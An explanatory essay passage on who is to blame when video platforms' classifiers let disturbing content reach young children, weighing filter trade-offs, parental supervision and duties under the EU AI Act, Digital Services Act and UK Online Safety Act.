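An uploader who puts a cheerful thumbnail on a torture scene is to blame if a child watches it, but the platform can be to blame too. Blaming one does not reduce the blame on the other. If nursery staff carelessly leave a gate open and a stranger walks in meaning harm, the staff are still at fault, and the stranger is no less guilty. The platform also played an active part by storing the video and perhaps recommending it to the child.

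An uploader's intent can still affect how much the platform could have done to prevent an error. If an uploader invents a trick that careful testing would not have revealed, the platform has a good excuse at first, but the excuse weakens once people report the trick. That excuse does not cover the disturbing videos that Papadamou and colleagues found still online after years. When a child comes across a horror parody that its creator made in good faith for teenagers, there is no attacker to blame.

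The company that develops a classifier may not be the platform that uses it. The developer knows which attacks the tests included and which categories did worst, while the platform knows who will be watching and how much an error would hurt them. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, average robust accuracy was about 44 per cent, but accuracy for cats was 17 per cent. A developer who reported only the average would be withholding something the platform needs. If the developer discloses that the tests covered only tiny changes to pixels, and the platform still relies on the classifier against people who can choose any thumbnail, the platform is at fault.

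### Whether foreseeing errors makes the platform answerable

A large platform can predict that its filter will miss some harmful videos, though not which ones. That knowledge alone can't make it blameworthy for every miss. A postal service knows that it will deliver some threatening letters, and a library knows that some child will find a book too frightening. If foreseeing harm were enough for blame, nobody could run either one without constantly being at fault.

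A platform that foresees harm is obliged to look for precautions, and its blame for rejecting one depends on how the harm it would have prevented compares with the harm it would have caused. Suppose a filter misses 1,000 harmful videos a month, and the platform thinks showing one is 50 times as bad as withholding a harmless one. A change that stops 900 of them but blocks 500 harmless videos prevents 90 times as much harm as it causes, so a platform that refuses it has little defence. If the change would stop only 10 and block 5,000 harmless videos, it would cause ten times as much harm as it prevents. The platform can justifiably reject that change, even though it knows that 10 children may suffer as a result.

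Being answerable for an error can also mean having to explain it, correct it and try to prevent the next one, without necessarily being to blame. A platform has these duties even when no reasonable precaution would have worked, because it chose the threshold, earns money from the service, and is the only party that can see a pattern across millions of viewings. Because its errors are foreseeable, a platform is answerable in this weaker sense for all of them, but it is to blame only for those it could reasonably have prevented.

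### Whether parents can catch what filters miss

If a parent watches with a child a fifth of the time and immediately stops every harmful video that comes on, four-fifths of the harmful videos still play. Checking videos in advance helps less than it seems to, because the parent sees the same title and thumbnail that the uploader disguised. Suppose the filter misses 10 per cent of harmful videos and a parent, judging by the thumbnail, also misses 10 per cent. If their mistakes were independent, 1 per cent would get past both. But if the parent misses half of the videos that fooled the filter, 5 per cent get past both.

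Parents know whether their child is afraid of monsters, and it is reasonable to expect them to choose an app with a narrower selection and stay within earshot of a two-year-old. But nobody can preview an endless series of recommendations, so a platform that plays the next video automatically should not rely on an adult to approve each one.

Relying on parents to supervise also changes which children bear the errors. A parent with two jobs or three other children cannot supervise as closely as one with a free afternoon. If supervision is the main safeguard, the filter's mistakes will most harm the children whose parents have the least time, even if the filter treats every child the same.

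### Viewers too young to recognise or report harm

An adult who gets a phishing email can doubt it, delete it, report it or ask the bank for help, but a three-year-old who gets a disturbing cartoon can do almost none of this. A small child who taps on a picture of Elsa also hasn't agreed to risk an unpleasant surprise in exchange for a wider choice of videos, as an adult might.

Toddlers can't report a video, so a lack of complaints does not suggest that the filter is working for them. If the platform retrains the filter on reports, the data will come mostly from older viewers, and the filter may get worse for the youngest without anyone noticing. The platform therefore has to look for these errors itself, for example by reviewing random samples of what small children watch.

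After a successful appeal, YouTube can restore a creator's video and repay the lost income, but it can't undo what a child has seen. This supports a stricter threshold for the youngest viewers, though creators' losses still matter. A platform can often protect children and limit those losses by keeping a doubtful video out of small children's recommendations while leaving it available, and earning money, elsewhere.

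### What the law requires

Of the three main laws, only the European Union's AI Act mentions adversarial examples. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must include measures against inputs designed to make the model err and against tampering with training data. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The article does not set a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy.

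Under the Act's 2024 text, these duties apply from 2 August 2026 to a list of high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The list of high-risk uses does not include spam filters or systems that sort videos for children. Cars fall under separate vehicle legislation, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly.

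For video platforms, the EU's Digital Services Act matters more. Article 28 requires online platforms that minors can use to take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect their privacy, safety and security. It also bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. The largest platforms, including YouTube, must also assess and reduce risks to children across their whole service. These duties have applied to the first group of very large platforms since August 2023. Article 28 has applied to other platforms since February 2024, with an exemption for small firms. The Commission published guidelines on complying with Article 28 in July 2025.

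Under the same Act, a platform that removes a creator's video or stops payments because it considers the content illegal or against its rules must normally give reasons. The creator then has at least six months to complain, free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. The creator can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision does not bind the platform.

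Under the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act, services that children are likely to use must assess the risks to them and run proportionate systems to protect them. The children's safety duties took effect on 25 July 2025. Services must use systems designed to prevent children of any age from encountering pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must also protect children from other harmful content if their age group is at risk from it. Such content includes realistic depictions of serious violence against a fictional creature, which might cover some fake cartoons but probably not a crudely drawn one in which a dentist tortures Peppa Pig. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

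Under both the Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act, regulators assess a platform's measures, so a platform does not break the law just because one harmful video gets past them. This is close to the moral position that foreseeable errors oblige a platform to take reasonable precautions, not to be perfect. Early enforcement concentrated on other failures. In October 2025 the Commission asked YouTube for information about its recommendation system after reports that harmful content was reaching minors, but a request for information is not a finding of wrongdoing. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned transparency and deceptive design. The same month, Ofcom fined the pornography company AVS Group £1 million for inadequate age checks. A regulator can verify age checks much more easily than it can measure how often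 a filter mistakes a disturbing cartoon for a suitable one.
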